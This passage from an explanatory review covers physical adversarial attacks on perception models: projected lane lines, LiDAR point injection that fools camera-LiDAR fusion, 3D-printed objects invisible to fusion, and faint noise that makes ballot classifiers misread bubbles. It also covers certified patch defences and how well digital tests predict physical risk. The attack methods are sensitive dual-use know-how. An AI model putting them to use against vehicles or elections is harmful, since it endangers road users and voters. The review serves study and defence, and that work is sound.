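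The only physical attack used a projector to cast false lane lines on the track, which changed the steering command by an average of 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale. An attacker who already had access to the software could change the command directly, which moved it by 0.72. Altering the camera image with the iterated gradient method changed the command by 0.42, but the calculation ran on the vehicle's computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, which a monitor could easily detect. The projector had almost no effect on the frame rate.

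The projected lines show that a physical attack can change a vehicle's steering when the model's output controls it directly. The vehicle had no second sensor to check the camera against, and it drove too slowly for the result to be strong evidence about a car on a road.

### How a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors, usually cameras, LiDAR and radar. In early fusion, the software combines the measurements before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their results, for instance by checking whether a LiDAR box overlaps a camera box in the camera image.

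The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system handles disagreement between the two. Suppose an attack hides a car from the camera 90% of the time, and the LiDAR misses it 2% of the time for unrelated reasons. If one detection is enough, the system misses the car in 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of cases. If both sensors must detect the car, the system misses it just over 90% of the time. Requiring both detections protects better against attacks that add false objects, so neither rule is best against both kinds of attack.

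Researchers have seldom tested their attacks against sensor fusion. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* counts four such tests among 59 attacks on object detection or localisation.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence that fusion helps. The researchers added up to 200 false LiDAR points, arranged in the pattern of a car, to recorded driving scenes in places where the camera showed no car. Three of four fusion models generally accepted the false car less than 5% of the time. The fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

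### Agreeing with the camera

The same researchers then found a way to defeat fusion by attacking only the LiDAR. A single camera shows an object's direction but not its distance. Every point that falls inside a car's outline in the image lies in a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance. If an attacker puts false LiDAR points in that region, in front of the real car or behind it, they appear consistent with the image.

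In one example, a real car 25 m away produced 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added a random cluster of 20 points 7 m further back. The fusion model placed the car at the false points and detected nothing at its true position.

All the models tested were vulnerable. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 m away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false detection. This is a best case for the attacker, because an attacker cannot try many combinations on a passing car.

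A gradually changing attack could also fool a tracker. At a simulated junction, Hallyburton and colleagues injected ten clusters over two seconds, each at a different distance, so that a waiting car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight, and the predicted path led to a collision about a second later. In another test, Baidu's Apollo braked hard for a false car. The researchers ran Apollo on altered sensor recordings and then replayed its commands in a simulator, so this was not a full closed-loop test.

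The physical demonstration used a stationary VLP-16 lidar. The attack needs control over distance, though not a precise pattern. Timing randomisation should therefore make it much harder, but the VLP-16 lacks this feature.

### One object for two sensors

Sensor fusion protects a car only if the attacker cannot mislead all the sensors at once. An attacker who puts an object on the road can affect several sensors without aiming at any of them. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape made fusion software miss it, an effect confirmed with a real camera and LiDAR.

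The object was harder to design than a sticker because the usual gradient search fails. A LiDAR pulse either hits an edge or misses it, and the software then summarises the points in each grid cell, so a small change in shape can have no effect or a sudden one. The design method had to handle both problems. The finished object also worked on fusion software other than the one used to design it.

Attackers can also send separate signals to each sensor. Khan and colleagues simulated aiming an infrared laser at the camera while adding false LiDAR points, and the fusion software reported false objects with high confidence. On a road, both signals would have to indicate the same object in the same place for as long as the car needs to react. The simulation did not test whether an attacker could aim and time the signals that well.

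Making the sensors disagree may be easier. In tests on recorded driving data, *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* reports that delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. Tracking has a similar weakness. When a car's label changed to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track. The new track was too short for the software to predict where the car would go.

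## Whether digital tests predict physical risk

Most measurements of how well a model resists adversarial examples are digital, because a developer can attack thousands of image files overnight, whereas testing with a real car and a real sign takes people, equipment and a road. These measurements help predict physical risk only if the attacks in the test resemble ones a physical attacker could carry out.

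### Two sets of attacks

The case for digital tests starts from the fact that an attacker with full control of the data can do at least as much as any physical attacker on the same sensors. Every physical attack reaches the model as an array of numbers, T(z, scene), and the digital attacker could write the same numbers directly. A model that no digital change could mislead would therefore also resist attacks with stickers, lamps or loudspeakers.

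A digital test must limit how much the attacker can change the image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of an empty road, and a detector that reported no sign would be right. The limit has to keep the correct answer the same, and most testers allow only small changes, such as 16 brightness steps per pixel. Physical attackers work under different limits, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes that their changes are often conspicuous.

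The four-pixel stop sign detector shows how much the choice of limit matters. It reports a sign if the score is above zero.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel | Score | Sign detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Digital, each pixel set separately | 5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Digital, each pixel set separately | 10 | −0.4 | No |
| Lamp that brightens all pixels equally | 40 | 0.2 | Yes |
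| Pale sticker over pixel 4 | 60 | −2.0 | No |

A digital score can overstate or understate physical risk, because the digital test includes patterns that no lamp or sticker can produce and excludes the large change that the sticker makes. This detector would pass a test that allowed five steps, although a sticker over one pixel easily defeats it. If the test allowed ten steps, the detector would fail, although an attacker with only this lamp could not hide the sign even with 40.

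### The same kinds of attack on file and on paper

Research on ballot readers shows both errors. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who has compromised a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a classifier reads the bubble as filled. Six election security experts looked at printed examples and voted on how strong the noise could be before people would notice it.

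The researchers tested four classifiers against six kinds of attack, first using image files and then using printed and scanned bubbles. The table shows each classifier's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Classifier | Lowest accuracy, files | Lowest accuracy, prints |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 97.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 70.8% |
| SVM | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| CaiT | 49.8% | 50.1% |

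The digital test ranked the classifiers in almost exactly the wrong order. ResNet-20 misclassified every digital file under the strongest attacks, but when the attacked images were printed and scanned, it did nearly as well as on unaltered prints, where it scored 97.6%. An election office that relied on the digital results would have preferred the SVM or CaiT. Half of the test bubbles were blank, and Kamal and colleagues found that a classifier often misreads all the blank bubbles and none of the filled ones. An accuracy of 50% may therefore mean that the classifier reads every blank bubble as filled, which is the error the attacker wants. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of printing, because the scans also went through a network that removes noise.

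*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment for attackers who don't know the model's weights. One attack, which repaints random squares and keeps the changes that help, cut ResNet-20's accuracy to 0.4% on digital images but had no effect on prints. An attack designed on a surrogate model worked better on prints, where ResNet-20's accuracy was 60.4%, than on digital images, where it was still 93.8%. The researchers had retrained the surrogate on scanned bubbles for the printed version, so the two figures come from different images. Even so, anyone relying on the digital result would have underestimated the risk from an attacker who prepares for the printer and scanner.

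The success rate on paper determines how many ballots the attacker has to alter. In a large two-candidate election, the formula that Kamal and colleagues derive is approximately

share of ballots to alter = margin ÷ (1 + margin − leader's share).

If the leader has 50% of the vote and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%. It assumes that every altered bubble works and that officials discard ballots with two marks. If only one altered bubble in ten worked, the attacker would need to alter about 20% of the ballots. The threat is still hypothetical because US elections have not fully adopted machine learning for this task.

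### Adding physical limits to a digital test

A tester can make a digital attack more realistic by allowing only physically possible changes. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) does this for systems that recognise people's movements from how their bodies alter Wi-Fi signals in a room. In one of its datasets, each example contains 85,500 numbers, measured from three antennas at 114 frequencies and 250 moments. A digital attacker can change each number separately, but a real transmitter cannot, because its interference affects neighbouring frequencies, moments and antennas in similar ways.

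The researchers therefore smoothed each attack across frequency, time and antennas while computing it. They tested five models on two tasks. In activity recognition, any wrong answer counted as a success. In identification, the attacker had to make the model misidentify someone as a particular other person.

| Task and data | Success without physical limits | Success with physical limits |
|---|---|---|
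| Activity, laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity, homes and offices | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identification, laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identification, homes and offices | 2.2% | 5.4% |

For activity recognition, the attack appeared two to four times as successful in the unrestricted test as in the test with limits. The limits also made attacks slower to compute. For one model, the time per example rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, while the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%. The averages in the table combine results that varied widely across models and attack strengths. The first average has a standard deviation of 44.6 percentage points.

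The rise from 2.2% to 5.4% looks like a flaw in the search. The unrestricted attacker could have used any attack that meets the physical limits, so it should never do worse. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern "hardness inversion" and treats it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did not transmit any of these signals, so the restricted figures are estimates of what a radio attacker could do. But their finding that digital tests overstate the risk fits earlier evidence. LiDAR researchers had assumed that a laser could place any pattern of false points, but this later worked on only one of nine sensors. Sign attacks that fooled research models mostly failed on four commercial cars.

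### A guarantee against one patch

A digital test can put an upper limit on a physical risk if it covers everything the physical attacker might do. Certified patch defences are meant to do this for one kind of attack. Their guarantees cover any pattern an attacker puts in one region of limited size, including every pattern a printer could produce there.

Voting can guarantee that a patch of limited size won't change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pieces of a picture separately, each label counts as one vote, and a patch of the allowed size can touch at most nine pieces. If "stop sign" has 60 votes and the next label has 35, the attacker can move at most nine votes from "stop sign" to that label. "Stop sign" still wins by 51 to 44, whatever is on the patch.

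PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, compares masked copies of the whole picture instead. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used it with 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides any allowed patch. The software works as follows:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, return that label.
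2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes that test, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to a picture if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every choice of one or two masks, 666 in all. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch, and mask M hides it. With M in place, the picture is the same as it would be without the attack, so its label is correct and stays correct when a second mask is added. If all 36 labels agree, they match M's label and are correct. If M's label is in the minority, it passes step 2. A wrong minority label cannot pass, because one of the masks added to it is M, which restores the correct label. So if M's label is in the majority, the software returns the majority label, which is correct.

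Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this guarantee holds. With an ordinary classifier, certified accuracy was at most 4.8% on 2,000 German traffic signs, because a single mask could hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. Saxena and colleagues raised it to 60.0% by training a classifier on masked signs. The defended system correctly classified 93.7% of unaltered signs and 85.7% of signs with patches computed against the undefended classifier.

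*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy on everyday photographs with a patch covering 2% of the picture: 62.1% for PatchCleanser and 75.5% for its own, faster method. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because CertMask's voting rule appears to have a flaw. In the tests, six masks covered each possible patch, and when the votes disagree, CertMask accepts a label that gets exactly six. An attacker could apparently win by turning exactly six votes from masks that don't cover the patch to the same wrong label and leaving the rest correct.

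The limit on size is strict. The patches on the traffic signs covered 2.4% of the picture, equivalent to a sticker about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign that fills the frame. Certified accuracy falls almost in a straight line as the allowed patch grows, according to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025). The guarantee for one patch doesn't cover several separate stickers, like the blocks Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign. It also doesn't cover a poster over the whole sign, film on the lens, stripes of light or a blurred picture. The camera's blur and colour processing can spread the effect of even one small sticker beyond its edges, so the masks need a margin.

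A car also has no clean copy of the scene to check. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier masking defences can return the right label for an attacked picture but cannot certify that label once the patch has changed the classifier's original answer. Their method, which uses up to four masks, achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. It assumes each picture contains at most one patch.

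### Knocking over the sign

Real attackers may have no reason to limit themselves to a patch or a faint pattern. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of attacker freedom, based on what the attacker must preserve.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input in ways nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
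| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that looks real to people | Wearing a disguise past a camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries the required content | Sending spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed an attacker who is given a random picture and can change it only slightly. This is closest to the first row, the only one for which they couldn't find a convincing real case. The size of a numerical change is also a poor measure of what people notice. For example, moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can greatly change many pixel values.

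Gilmer and colleagues showed that a good score may mean little. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that its designers had trained to withstand a limited change to each pixel. Nobody had yet broken it within that limit, though small changes measured in other ways did fool it. When the researchers altered only the background, with no limit on how much they could change it, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model.

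The best-known example is the stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down hides it from the camera in any light and from any angle, while a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's model. Signs also blow over in storms, so cars have to cope with missing signs even without an attack.

Attackers can also leave the input unchanged and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences against small changes to the input make such mistakes more common, which makes this approach easier.

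### Reasons to care about subtle attacks

Knocking over a sign differs somewhat from altering it. Human drivers notice that the sign is down, and someone will probably put it back up. A sticker that people ignore could stay in place for months and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they argue that an attacker who can't manage a subtle change will use an obvious one. This is a good reason to defend against obvious changes as well as subtle ones, which can still do harm.

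The ballot attack is close to the example missing from the table. Voters would notice a dark mark in an empty bubble, so the noise has to be faint. A compromised printer could add it to thousands of ballots.

An attacker can also search for a single input that the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. A model with a tiny error rate on random pictures may still fail every time on that input. Goodfellow also co-wrote Gilmer's paper, and argues in a separate passage of it that errors matter more for security when they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Errors caused by small-change attacks often have these properties, whereas an attacker who knocks over stop signs has to do each one by hand.

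Small-change tests also have uses outside security. Goodfellow calls them a "toy game" for basic research. Testing a model on millions of new pictures requires knowing the right answer for each. If a new picture differs only slightly from a photograph of a cat, the tester can assume it still shows a cat, so nobody has to label it. Testers limit the size of the change to keep the label correct, and Goodfellow would prefer to test every possible input if there were a way to label them all. On this view, a bad score reveals a real weakness in the model, but doing well on the test is not evidence that a product is secure.

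A buyer also has to weigh the score against accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one comparison that Goodfellow discusses, a defended model made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. Attackers are unlikely to alter as many as one road sign in fourteen. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, whereas an attacker would choose the junction where a missed sign does the most harm.

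### What attackers have done outside research

Most of the attacks that Gilmer and colleagues documented in 2018 were crude. People illegally streaming pay-per-view events cropped the video or filmed a television screen to get past copyright filters, and others hid films inside 360-degree videos. Spammers put their text into specially made images, and malware authors rewrote their code to avoid detection. Later, protesters in Hong Kong reportedly pointed lasers at facial recognition cameras, and other attackers injected fake video into identity checks.

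These attackers had a motive and a system they could reach. They chose methods that needed no gradient, and they did not try to keep the change small. Tests limited to faint patterns would not have covered these attacks. These cases are good evidence that attackers prefer easy methods when those work, and that systems open to uploads from anyone need protection against large changes to the input.

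None of these cases involves a calculated sticker on a road sign, but that is weak evidence that such stickers are harmless. If a sticker causes a car to miss a sign, the car's records may look the same as after an ordinary error, and investigators would have to examine the sign to learn the cause. Attackers also had little to gain in 2018, because few cars on the road would have acted on a misread sign without a human driver to correct them.
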